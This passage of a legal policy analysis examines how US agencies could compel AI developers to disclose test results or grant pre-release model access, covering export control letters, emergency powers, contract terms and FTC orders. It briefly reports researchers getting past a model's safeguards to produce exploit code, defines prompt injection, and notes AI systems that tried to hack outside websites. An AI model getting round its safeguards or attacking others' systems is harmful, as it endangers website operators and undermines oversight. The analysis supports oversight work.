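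Baker has written that companies sometimes cooperate simply because the government has a power it could use. Leading developers other than Anthropic had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. The threat did not work against Anthropic, and the Pentagon ended up removing a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". An official in 2023 could have mentioned Title I in a negotiation, but would have needed another plan if the developer refused.

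### Export controls and "is informed" letters

Export controls can stop a developer from sending a model abroad without a licence. They cannot make it hand over the model, but an agency that grants licences can ask for something in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists more than 3,000 items, which can include software, that companies need a licence to export to at least some countries. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export.

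BIS has to write a rule to change the list, but it can restrict a single company's exports by sending an "is informed" letter. The letter notifies the company that a particular export now needs a licence because the item might go to a prohibited use or user, such as a foreign military. It takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment. LawAI's example is the letter BIS sent to the chipmaker Nvidia on 26 August 2022, in the same month that GPT-4 finished training. That letter required licences for exports of certain chips to China and Russia.

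An official who wanted such a letter for a language model would have faced a problem, because developers sold remote access to their models. A foreign customer of GPT-4 typed queries into a website or program and received replies, while the model stayed on computers controlled by OpenAI and its partners. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown note that companies have relied widely on these opinions. They also mention a bill in Congress that would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

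A developer could also have escaped the controls by publishing its weights, because the export rules generally exempt software and data that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Officials could have tried to stop the developer before it published, but an order that forbids speech in advance is a "prior restraint", which the First Amendment allows only rarely. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software for this reason. Whether the government could block the publication of weights remains unsettled, but LawAI thinks it might have a stronger case for restricting weights than source code, because weights only tell a computer what to do and no human can read them.

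In 2023, BIS's legal authority would have been strongest over unpublished weights that a developer wanted to copy to a data centre abroad or show to foreign employees. BIS can restrict private software in much the same way as physical goods, usually without a First Amendment problem. A BIS letter restricting these transfers would have been very disruptive for a developer with many foreign researchers, even if its customers noticed nothing.

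### The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign country or foreign national. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

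The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter's wording also covered the British government testers who had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

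According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same.

Lutnick relied on two provisions already in force in 2023. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a BIS rule covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The Mayer Brown lawyers called the letter unprecedented. They thought Commerce was treating the model itself as controlled technology for the first time, abandoning its position on remote access, and using a rule about particular countries to restrict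 foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but Anthropic complied and negotiated.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

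During those 18 days Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. When the controls ended, it promised the government expanded early access to future models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security. Anthropic would let officials test the models and their safeguards before release, with help from its staff, and would reserve computing power for the tests. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* presents the early-access offer as part of what ended the dispute.

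It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the restriction. US officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years. Anthropic says its promises combine that earlier work with new proposals. In a letter quoted by ITPro, Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's agreement to find and fix security risks, which is not the same as access. A different developer gave a clearer sign of pressure on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off. It announced that it had shown the government its next models and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

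Anthropic had refused the Pentagon in February and sued it in March, yet it obeyed the Commerce Department within hours. Probably part of the reason is that the Pentagon couldn't get what it wanted without Anthropic's agreement, whereas Commerce could wait during a dispute while Anthropic lost the use of its two newest models. Anthropic said it had deployed one of them to hundreds of millions of people.

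An official in 2023 would have had less leverage, because a developer whose model is still unreleased loses no customers when the letter arrives. The pressure would have built only as the launch date approached. Officials would have wanted the letter because they did not know what the model could do, but to justify it they would have needed some reason to think the model dangerous. Lutnick had the Amazon report, which existed because Fable 5 was already on sale. With GPT-4, the official would have had little more than OpenAI's own finding that the model did poorly at building exploits. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a "blunt tool" for this purpose. A judge in 2023 might have been more critical if the government had admitted that it only wanted to examine the model.

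### Emergency economic powers

Once the president has declared a national emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets him "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. LawAI suggests that the government could use this power to require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. Such a requirement would be closer to pre-deployment testing than anything in an export control letter.

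The emergency must arise wholly or largely outside the United States. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and it was still in force in 2023, so the president would not have needed to declare a new one. Executive Order 14110 relied on that emergency when it directed Commerce to make cloud computing companies identify their foreign customers. An official could have argued that it also covered a model that might help foreign hackers.

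IEEPA does not reach a sale from one American to another, so a developer could have released a model within the US without any evaluation. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a court would count a model's weights among them. Courts may not read the Act broadly enough to fill these gaps. By February 2026 the Supreme Court had struck down the core of the emergency tariffs President Trump had imposed under it.

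### Conditions in federal contracts

The government can also ask for access as a customer. The Procurement Act lets the president set policy for federal purchasing, and courts generally uphold a contract condition if it has a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI expects that a condition promoting AI safety would pass this lenient test. The government could have added a standard clause to every AI contract prohibiting the supplier from releasing an advanced model until officials had tested it. Conditions on research grants would be harder to impose by executive order, because Congress holds most of the power to set them.

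Such a clause could give officials any access the supplier was willing to sell, including fine-tuning, and a court could enforce it as a contract. But it binds only companies that want the government's business. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" was also a contract condition. Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, yet Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers rather than accept the condition. The government had even less business to withhold from Anthropic in 2023, because defense and intelligence agencies did not start using Claude until 2024.

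LawAI suggests closing this gap by barring federal contractors from dealing with any AI company that rejects the conditions, and thinks courts would probably allow it. The 2026 litigation gives some reason for doubt, because the California court held that Hegseth had exceeded his authority by banning defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He was using a supply chain statute, so the ruling does not settle what a president could do under the Procurement Act, but a developer facing such a boycott would cite it.

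## FTC study orders under section 6(b)

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can question almost any company, including one that sells nothing to the government. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 lets it question companies to learn how an industry works, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law.

Section 6(b), in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, allows the FTC to require a company to provide "reports or answers in writing to specific questions" about its organisation, business, conduct, practices and management, and its relations with other companies and individuals. The FTC decides the form of the answers and whether they must be given under oath, and it sets a reasonable deadline.

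The power applies to any business that affects commerce, apart from banks, credit unions and a few others that have their own regulators. But the FTC Act counts an organization as a corporation only if it operates for its own profit or that of its members, so a charity might claim to be exempt. ARC, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4, could have tried this argument if the FTC had asked for its notes, though the FTC could have asked OpenAI for the results instead.

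In 2023, using section 6(b) would have avoided two of the disputes over the Defense Production Act. First, the FTC does not have to show a link to national defense. Second, it can require "annual" as well as special reports, so Congress has plainly authorised a continuing duty to report, whereas BIS had to infer one from the Defense Production Act's more general wording. The FTC has studied the tobacco industry for decades.

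The FTC may only pursue inquiries "necessary to its duties", so a developer could still have argued that attack code is a matter for the police or the Pentagon. The FTC could have replied that consumers are among the victims of hacking. It seems to take a broad view of its role today. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The companies had recently disclosed that their systems had tried to hack outside websites, but the FTC did not give its reasons for the investigation.

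### From the commissioners' vote to daily penalties

FTC staff draft the order and the commissioners vote on whether to issue it, so an official in another department who wanted an order would have had to persuade a majority of them. Drafting need not take long. For example, press reports in late 2023 about investments in AI developers led to a study that the commissioners approved in January 2024.

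The FTC must get clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act before putting the same questions to ten or more companies. It can avoid this by asking fewer, and it sent its two sets of orders on AI to five and seven companies. So few companies were building frontier models in 2023 that the limit would hardly have mattered.

The FTC then serves the order on each company. A covering letter from the FTC (2025) shows that it used Federal Express that year. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024), a template for the orders it sent that January, requires the company to arrange a call with FTC staff within 14 days. The company must also list any questions it cannot fully answer and name whoever holds the missing information. The full report is due 45 days after service, and a company official must swear to it. If an answer is incomplete, the company must explain why.

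The template also includes an instruction not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries, although companies must hand over anything they already have from them. An official seeking Google DeepMind's test results would have needed to check which legal entity held them, and perhaps to send that entity a separate order.

A company that objects can petition the FTC to limit or quash the order. The full Commission, which issued the order, decides these petitions. If the company still does not answer, the FTC can ask a federal court to compel it. The FTC can also send a notice of default, and thirty days later the company becomes liable for a penalty for each further day of delay, according to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025).

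In *United States v. National Biscuit Co* (1938), a federal judge in New York held that the daily penalty didn't apply to a company that had not answered an FTC questionnaire. The judge reasoned that the power to send questionnaires comes from the words "answers in writing" in section 6(b), while the penalty in section 10 refers to "annual and special reports". The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the FTC's overview makes no such distinction. The FTC also titled both of its AI orders "Order to File a Special Report", which would make the argument harder to use today.

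The FTC uses two other kinds of compulsory process when it investigates a possible breach of the law. A subpoena can require documents and testimony. A civil investigative demand (CID) can require the same, plus written answers and "tangible things", and the FTC can serve one on a company outside the United States. Companies can object to either in the same way as to a 6(b) order, and the FTC again needs a court to enforce them.

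### Who else in government may see the answers

The FTC may publish what it learns if this is in the public interest, but it may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. In its AI studies, it promised to report such information only in aggregate or without names. The FTC's secretary also told companies they would normally get ten days' notice before the FTC disclosed anything they had marked "confidential" (Tabor, 2024).

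The rules for sharing answers within government are a bigger problem for an official who wants experts to assess a model. The FTC may give confidential information to a federal or state law enforcement agency if an officer of that agency first certifies that it will keep the information confidential and use it only for law enforcement. The FBI could qualify if it was investigating a crime, but a Pentagon team that wanted to know how well a model wrote exploits probably could not.

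FTC staff would probably have had to judge the answers themselves, unless the developer agreed to let others see them. The team's lawyers might argue that the Act only forbids the FTC to "make public" a trade secret, and that showing it to another department does not make it public. But under that reading, Congress would not have needed to write an exception for law enforcement agencies.

British officials would have had the same difficulty. The FTC can share information with foreign law enforcement agencies and use its powers on their behalf when they are investigating fraud or deception. A British consumer regulator might have used this route to question a company in California, but a team that only wanted to test models would have had no such investigation to cite.

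### The study of AI partnerships

The FTC does not appear to have sent a 6(b) order to OpenAI or Anthropic before October 2023. Its July 2023 demand to OpenAI was a civil investigative demand (CID), not a 6(b) order. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report on the agency's first study of the two companies, describes earlier work but mentions no previous order to either. Some of their rivals and investors had received orders. In February 2020 the FTC asked Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft about smaller companies they had bought without having to notify the merger authorities, and it published the results 19 months later.

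In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024). The FTC wanted to know how the cloud companies' investments in Anthropic and OpenAI might affect competition. By the time of the FTC's staff report, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic.

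The order had five groups of questions. The FTC asked for the agreements and the reasons for them, and asked each company to describe its influence over its partner, including over decisions about who could use the partner's products. It also asked for senior managers' documents on the effects of the deals and on any exclusive or "privileged access" to a partner's products, and for copies of anything the companies had given other governments in related inquiries. A US official could have used the same kind of request to find out what a developer had told the UK government.

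The FTC did not ask for safety test results or for use of a model. The contracts it read showed that cloud companies investing in AI developers had better access than the government, including much of what an official would have wanted. Staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies, to varying degrees, intellectual property and performance data relating to the developers' most advanced models. Some agreements may also have let the partners place engineers inside each other's businesses.

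The FTC had kept its questions narrow so that the study would be quick, but the companies were still supplying information in September 2024, eight months after the orders. The commissioners voted to release the report on 17 January 2025, almost twelve months after the orders (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The FTC combined or anonymised confidential details in the report and warned that a term described there might not apply to all three partnerships.

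FTC officials could have read the answers long before the public saw the report. But if the FTC had sent a similar order when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the answers had come in at the same pace, the last would have arrived around April 2023, a month after the model's release.

### The orders on companion chatbots

The FTC's next study shows that it can ask about products before their release. The FTC announced that its commissioners voted 3–0 in September 2025 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The orders concerned companion chatbots, especially their effects on children.

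The commissioners justified the study with press reports that some companies had released companions without adequately checking whether they were safe for children. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* cites no other evidence of harm. By that standard, an official in spring 2023 had plenty of grounds for a study of GPT-4 and its successors, because OpenAI itself had reported that the model was skilled at drafting deceptive messages.

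The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) covers every companion product a company offers, "is developing or plans to deploy" in the United States. If the company built the underlying model, it must describe the data it used and how it trained, fine-tuned and red-teamed the model. The company must also describe its pre-launch assessments of possible harm, including the measures and thresholds it used and the safeguards it considered but rejected, give the job title of whoever approved the release, and supply representative samples of the product's output on certain subjects.

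The 2025 order also works better for a changing product, because the FTC asked for information up to the day the company fully complied. A developer that took six months to answer would have had to include tests it ran during those six months. The 2024 order generally covered the period up to its own date, so a company could leave out later events.

The chatbot study is less encouraging about speed. The page for the FTC's *6(b) Orders to File Special Report Regarding Advertising, Safety, and Data Handling* showed no report in August 2026, eleven months after the orders, and none seems to have appeared since. The FTC may have learned a lot from the answers, but outsiders cannot tell.

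### Three questions for spring 2023

Suppose that in April 2023 the FTC had decided to study the safety of large language models, and an official wanted to know whether a developer's next model would help with cyberattacks. The FTC could have asked:

1. What language models are you developing or planning to release in the United States? For each one, give the expected release date, the computing power used in training, and the name of anyone outside the company who has had access to it.
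2. What tests have you or your contractors run on each model's ability to find or exploit software vulnerabilities? For each test, give the version of the model, the prompts, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and the results, with a representative sample of the outputs.
3. What results would lead you to delay a release? Say who would decide, and which safeguards you have considered and rejected.

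All three ask about a company's business, conduct or practices, and the 2025 order contains close equivalents to most of them.

A tester would have learned from the first answer that the model existed, how large the training run was, and how long was left before release, but not whether the model could write an exploit. The answer would also have listed people the tester could talk to, although some of them would have signed confidentiality agreements.

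A tester would have learned most from the second answer. If the developer reported that the model had failed to write a working exploit, the details might show whether someone had tried five prompts with the safeguards on or a team of specialists had spent a month on a version without them. The month of testing would be much stronger evidence that the model couldn't do it. The sample outputs might also show that the model had come close. But, as with a BIS survey, the tester could not follow up with new prompts, and a developer that had run no such tests could truthfully answer "none".

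The third answer would have let officials compare the developer's plans with its later behaviour. If the developer had sworn that a particular result would lead it to delay a model, then got that result and released the model anyway, the FTC would have had reason to ask why.

### Whether an answer could include use of the model

An official might argue that section 6(b) covers access to a language model, because the section requires answers in writing to specific questions and a model produces them. The Act also lets the FTC choose the form of a report, so the official could ask for an account on the developer's system as the report.

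A court would almost certainly reject the use of a section 6(b) order to obtain access to a frontier model. The company itself must answer the order, possibly under oath, and nobody there can swear to what a model will say next. The answers must also concern the company's business and conduct. Section 6(b) has no equivalent to the reference to "property" in section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

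As under section 705, the FTC would have a better argument for making the company run the official's prompts and report the results. The FTC already makes companies produce new figures for its studies. In 2025, for example, it asked for the median number of minutes users spent on each chatbot per day, which a company without that figure would have to calculate from its records. The FTC could argue that typing a prompt into a model is no more burdensome than searching a database.

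The company would object, as it would to BIS, that this was a new experiment and not existing information. The wording of the FTC's orders supports that objection, because the FTC tells the company to answer from "books, records, correspondence, and other data and material" in its possession. The FTC could change that wording, but it would still have to show that an experiment it had designed was part of the company's "conduct" or "practices". A developer might run a few prompts to avoid an argument, but if it refused, the FTC would probably lose.

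The rules for CIDs mention "tangible things", which looks more promising, since a drive containing a model's weights is arguably a tangible thing. But the FTC can use a CID only to investigate a possible breach of the law, so the official would need some reason to suspect one.

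## The FTC's July 2023 demand to OpenAI

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research organisation in Washington, filed a complaint with the FTC on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), CAIDP called the model "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". By July the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand (CID). This is the only publicly known case before October 2023 in which a US agency used compulsory process to question a developer about its language models.

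CAIDP took most of its evidence about GPT-4 from OpenAI's own technical report and system card. It quoted OpenAI's finding that the model could repeat demeaning stereotypes, and noted that OpenAI had listed cybersecurity and the spread of weapons among the dangers. CAIDP said OpenAI had then sold the model "with full knowledge of these risks". CAIDP would have had much less evidence against a developer that published less about its tests.

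CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, stop further commercial releases of GPT-4 and ensure that safeguards were in place. CAIDP also claimed that nobody independent had assessed the model before release. ARC and other outside experts had assessed it, although OpenAI had picked them.

The law firm Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* reports that CAIDP sent the FTC a supplement on 10 July. On 13 July the Washington Post published the FTC's 20-page demand. Fortune (2023) reported that the FTC would not comment, but Michigan Public's *FTC investigating ChatGPT over potential consumer harm* (2023) reports that a person familiar with the matter confirmed the investigation.

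CAIDP later claimed on its case page, *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)*, that the demand closely followed its complaint and supplement. The complaint may well have helped, but the supplement probably came too late to matter, because the FTC would have needed more than three days to draft a demand that long. The FTC had also been warning companies about AI since 2021.

ArentFox Schiff pointed out in *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* that outsiders rarely learn of an FTC consumer protection investigation until the agency closes it or takes action. Other developers may have received demands that never leaked. In *FTC Launches Anticipated Investigation of OpenAI Inc*, Weisenberger (2023) thought it safe to assume that the FTC had more AI investigations under way.

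### What the FTC needs before it can send a CID

Under Section 20 of the FTC Act, which Congress added in 1980, the FTC can issue a CID only if it has "reason to believe" that a person may have material or information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice, or to a breach of competition law. The FTC doesn't need evidence that the recipient did anything wrong, so it could send a CID to a contractor that had tested a model while investigating the model's developer. Section 20's definition of "person" covers any legal entity, so a nonprofit such as ARC would probably find it harder to escape a CID than a 6(b) order.

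Unlike a study order, a CID must state the conduct under investigation and the law it might violate. A commissioner must sign it personally, acting under a Commission resolution. The FTC cannot avoid these rules by calling an investigation a study, because the Act requires it to follow the CID procedure when investigating unfair or deceptive practices, even if it relies on its section 6 powers.

The FTC can demand documents, written answers under oath, oral testimony and "tangible things", in any combination. Testimony would be especially useful to an official who wanted to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack. If a developer wrote that its model had failed to produce a working exploit, FTC staff could ask the engineer who ran the test how long the team had tried and whether the safeguards were on, and then follow up on the answers. The engineer could bring a lawyer, who could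 object on grounds such as legal privilege but could not otherwise interrupt. FTC staff would still learn only about tests that the company had already run.

A CID is harder to use for a model that the developer has not yet released. The Act defines an investigation as an inquiry into whether someone "is or has been engaged" in a violation, and a company has not yet misled customers about a product it has not told them about. In competition cases, the definition of a violation includes preparing for certain mergers, but it does not similarly cover a company preparing to launch a dangerous product.

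The FTC would therefore have to connect the unreleased model to something the developer had already done or said. A public promise might be enough. If a developer told customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, its test results for the next model would be relevant to whether that statement is true.

Shortly after the leak, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models for national security risks and sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. The law firm Alston & Bird suggested that the FTC might treat breaking these commitments as an unfair or deceptive practice. If so, the FTC could issue a compulsory demand to a company that broke a commitment, because the company had made it publicly.

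### Whether a model is a "tangible thing"

Congress added "tangible things" to section 20 in 1994, when it extended CIDs to competition cases. Congress did not define the phrase, so an official could have argued that it covers a drive containing GPT-4's weights.

OpenAI could have replied that the FTC would want the numbers on the drive, not the drive itself, and that numbers are not tangible. The surrounding rules also seem designed for physical evidence. The company must "submit" the things to an FTC custodian, who takes physical possession of them and is responsible for their use and return. This procedure works well for physical objects but is less suited to a file that anyone can copy in full, because returning a drive does not show that no copy remains.

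The official might have done better to call the weights a document. Section 20 covers "documentary material", which includes the original or a copy of any record, "tabulation" or other document. A file of weights is arguably a very large table of numbers. Because the FTC may inspect and copy documents, it would get a working copy of the model if this argument succeeded. OpenAI would have said that Congress meant papers that investigators could read for evidence. An investigator would have to run the weights, which takes specialised computers and goes well beyond inspection.

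On either argument, the official would also have had to show that the weights were relevant to a suspected violation. If the FTC suspected that ChatGPT spread falsehoods about people, its staff could check this with an ordinary account. The FTC would have a better case for the weights if it suspected OpenAI of lying about whether GPT-4 could write code for cyberattacks, because staff could not fully check that through the public version. Even then, a judge might ask why the FTC could not first read OpenAI's own test results.

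Section 20 mentions documents, things, answers and testimony, but not the use of a service, such as an account on a developer's system. The FTC therefore has some basis for demanding a copy of a model but almost none for demanding to type questions into one, although a developer would object far less to that. An official could have asked for the weights in the hope that OpenAI would offer an account as a compromise, but OpenAI could have petitioned the FTC to narrow the demand, or refused and left the FTC to go to court. The published accounts of the demand mention only questions and documents, so the FTC does not seem to have sought either the weights or an account.

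### Forty-nine questions and seventeen classes of documents

The demand contained 49 questions and asked for 17 classes of documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023). Search Engine Journal reported that the FTC wanted information going back to June 2020, a period that included the seven months when OpenAI had GPT-4 but had not released it. OpenAI had to meet FTC staff within 14 days to discuss the demand. The Washington Post seems to have published only part of the document. Alston & Bird noted that the FTC's definition of "Large Language Model" was in an unpublished portion.

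The FTC said it was investigating whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, or had exposed consumers to harm, "including reputational harm", by unfair or deceptive means. It also said it would consider whether to seek money from the company.

Several questions concerned training data. The FTC told OpenAI to describe the data behind each language model product it had made available, including the categories of content and the languages. Legal Dive quoted the FTC as asking whether OpenAI had obtained it by "scraping the data, purchasing it from third parties, or by other means". OpenAI also had to explain how it checked the data and what it did to remove personal information. OpenAI had claimed in its GPT-4 system card to remove such information "where feasible", which ArentFox Schiff read as a sign that some remained.

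The FTC then asked who took part in training, how people rated the model's answers, how OpenAI supervised those people, and how it retrained a model to make a new version. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC also requested the policies and procedures that OpenAI used to assess risk and safety before releasing a new product. OpenAI also had to describe the risks it had identified during training.

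In one question, the FTC asked OpenAI for complaints about specific cases in which its models had caused any of the "safety challenges" listed in the GPT-4 system card. These included false answers, disinformation, weapons, and the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. This was the closest the published questions came to addressing whether the models could help with cyberattacks. Officials would have learned from an honest answer whether anyone had complained that GPT-4 helped an attacker, but not whether the model was capable of helping one.

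The FTC asked in more detail about false statements, including what OpenAI had done to test whether its products could generate "statements about real individuals that are false, misleading, or disparaging", and what it did to prevent them. OpenAI had to explain how it handled complaints, how it decided whether someone was a public figure, and whether the model treated public figures differently.

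The FTC's security questions began with a March 2023 bug that had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and their payment information. The FTC asked how many users the bug affected, what information it exposed and how OpenAI responded. It also asked for every known case of "prompt injection", in which someone writes an input that makes a model ignore its instructions or bypass its filters. OpenAI had to describe its filters and the rules it set for outside companies that built products on its models.

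Finally, the FTC asked for OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about what its products could do, how accurate they were and what risks they carried. It also asked for any research into how well consumers understood them. Frankfurt Kurnit found this focus on marketing "particularly striking". The focus makes sense for an agency that polices deception, because FTC staff could compare what OpenAI told customers with the company's own records.

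### Questions about testing, but no request to test

Most of what the FTC wanted falls under the two lowest levels of access, facts about training and internal documents. At the lowest level, it asked a great deal about training data, but the law firms' summaries mention no questions about computing power or hardware, information an official would need to forecast the next model's abilities.

FTC staff could already query GPT-4 cheaply. OpenAI's March price list, which CAIDP copied into its complaint, charged 6 cents per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 12 cents per thousand of output for the version that accepted the longest inputs. A week before the demand became public, OpenAI announced that all its paying customers could build GPT-4 into their own software. An investigator could have asked the model about a few hundred real people for roughly $10 to $20 and checked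 the answers.

In the published pages, the FTC did not ask for any of the higher levels of access. It asked how the filters worked, how people had got around them, and what OpenAI did to control the risks when customers modified its models, but it did not ask for a model without filters or to modify a model. The questions focused on products that OpenAI had released. OpenAI would have had to describe its general procedure for approving new products, and the FTC could have worked out from this which tests the next model would face, but not the results of those tests.

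The FTC was probably right to ask for records, because it wanted to know what OpenAI had known and whether it had taken reasonable care. If FTC staff had found in August that ChatGPT invented a criminal past for someone, that would not have answered either question about OpenAI's conduct in March. Emails and test reports from March might have answered both. An official worried about cyberattacks would learn more from testing the model, because a developer can follow all its procedures and still release a model that writes exploits.

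### Authority, speech and motive

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked the demand in a letter to Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, on 11 September 2023. Cruz argued that Congress had never told the FTC to regulate AI, and that "fearmongering and fanciful speculation" did not amount to the "reason to believe" that section 20 requires. He asked Khan what evidence the FTC had before sending the demand, who had signed it, and whether the commissioners had voted.

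Section 20 only requires the FTC to have reason to believe that someone may have relevant information, so Cruz set the standard too high when he asked for proof that it had reason to believe OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had itself disclosed the March data leak and had publicly acknowledged that its models made things up. That was surely enough to justify questions on both subjects, even if OpenAI had broken no law.

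Cruz's objection to regulating design was more substantial. He said that the FTC had traditionally acted on the harm a product caused in use, and compared the new approach to regulating how companies design mobile phones in order to enforce the do-not-call list. Khan had written in the New York Times in May that the FTC should pursue "upstream" firms whose tools enabled fraud, as well as the fraudsters. The demand was at least partly about harm in use, since it covered a data leak and complaints from real people. But Cruz's objection would grow stronger the more an investigation focused on what a model might do, and it would apply fully to questions about cyberattacks that had not yet happened.

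Cruz also argued that questions about training data and "disinformation" would lead the FTC to police speech that the First Amendment protects, and he feared that OpenAI would have to "snitch" on users who had found ways around its filters. The First Amendment argument would have been much stronger against an order telling OpenAI what to filter, because asking about data does not forbid anyone to use it. But the questions about users could discourage people from testing a chatbot's limits, including researchers whose findings officials would want. The FTC could have reduced that problem by asking for the prompts without the users' names.

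The FTC responded to the charge that it lacked authority by saying that the law already covered AI. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in all but a few exempt industries. In April 2023 the FTC, the Justice Department and two other agencies said in a joint statement that their existing powers applied to automated systems. Mintz found precedents for both halves of the demand in the FTC's 2011 privacy settlement with Facebook and its 2002 action against the drug company Eli Lilly for disclosing the email addresses of more than 600 people who used Prozac.

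These precedents support an investigation into personal data and reputations, but they don't cover attack code. ArentFox Schiff suggested that the FTC might use its "means and instrumentalities" theory, which lets it pursue a company that supplies others with the means to harm consumers. A tool that made data breaches easy for many people might qualify, though this would expand the theory's use. The FTC would also have to show that consumers could not avoid the harm and that the tool's benefits did not outweigh it, which would be difficult for a model that also helps programmers find and fix the same vulnerabilities.

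Harold Furchtgott-Roth, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, questioned the FTC's motives. The FTC had just failed in court to block a takeover by Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he told Legal Dive that the demand "could be a leverage issue", though he admitted the timing might be a coincidence. He offered no other evidence, and the FTC had published a series of warnings about AI in the months before the court ruled.

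### OpenAI's response and the missing outcome

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on Twitter the day the demand leaked. He called it "very disappointing" that the request had started with a leak, and said this did "not help build trust". He also said he was confident that OpenAI followed the law, and wrote that "of course we will work with the FTC". OpenAI is not known to have challenged the demand.

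In November CAIDP urged the FTC to move the investigation forward and order safeguards for ChatGPT. Six days later, on 21 November, the FTC announced a change to its procedure for future cases. FTC staff normally need a resolution from the Commission before they can use compulsory process, according to National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update*. The commissioners voted 3–0 for a single ten-year resolution covering investigations of products and services that use AI, claim to use it, or claim to detect it. The FTC said this would streamline its staff's work while leaving the Commission to decide when to issue each CID.

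If an official had approached the FTC in spring 2023, the commissioners would have had to pass a resolution for the case unless an older one already covered it. The new resolution removed that step for AI cases but did not change section 20's other conditions or widen what the FTC could demand.

The FTC has not publicly announced a lawsuit, a settlement or a decision to close the 2023 investigation. ArentFox Schiff had warned that many FTC investigations end without action, and the FTC only sometimes publishes a letter when it closes one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center filed a further complaint about OpenAI with the FTC in October 2024 (EPIC, 2024). In March 2025, the FTC received a request for its records of an investigation into OpenAI's "anticompetitive practices" (Wayne, 2025). The request cited an Associated Press report on the 2023 demand and the FTC's press release on the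 2024 study of AI partnerships. The FTC acknowledged the request, but the request's public page shows no records or estimated completion date.

OpenAI's answers to the FTC came too late to inform a decision about GPT-4's release. The demand became public four months after OpenAI released the model and eleven months after it finished training the model. OpenAI may have given the FTC thousands of pages about how it tested GPT-4, or the two sides may have narrowed the demand to a few questions about the data leak.

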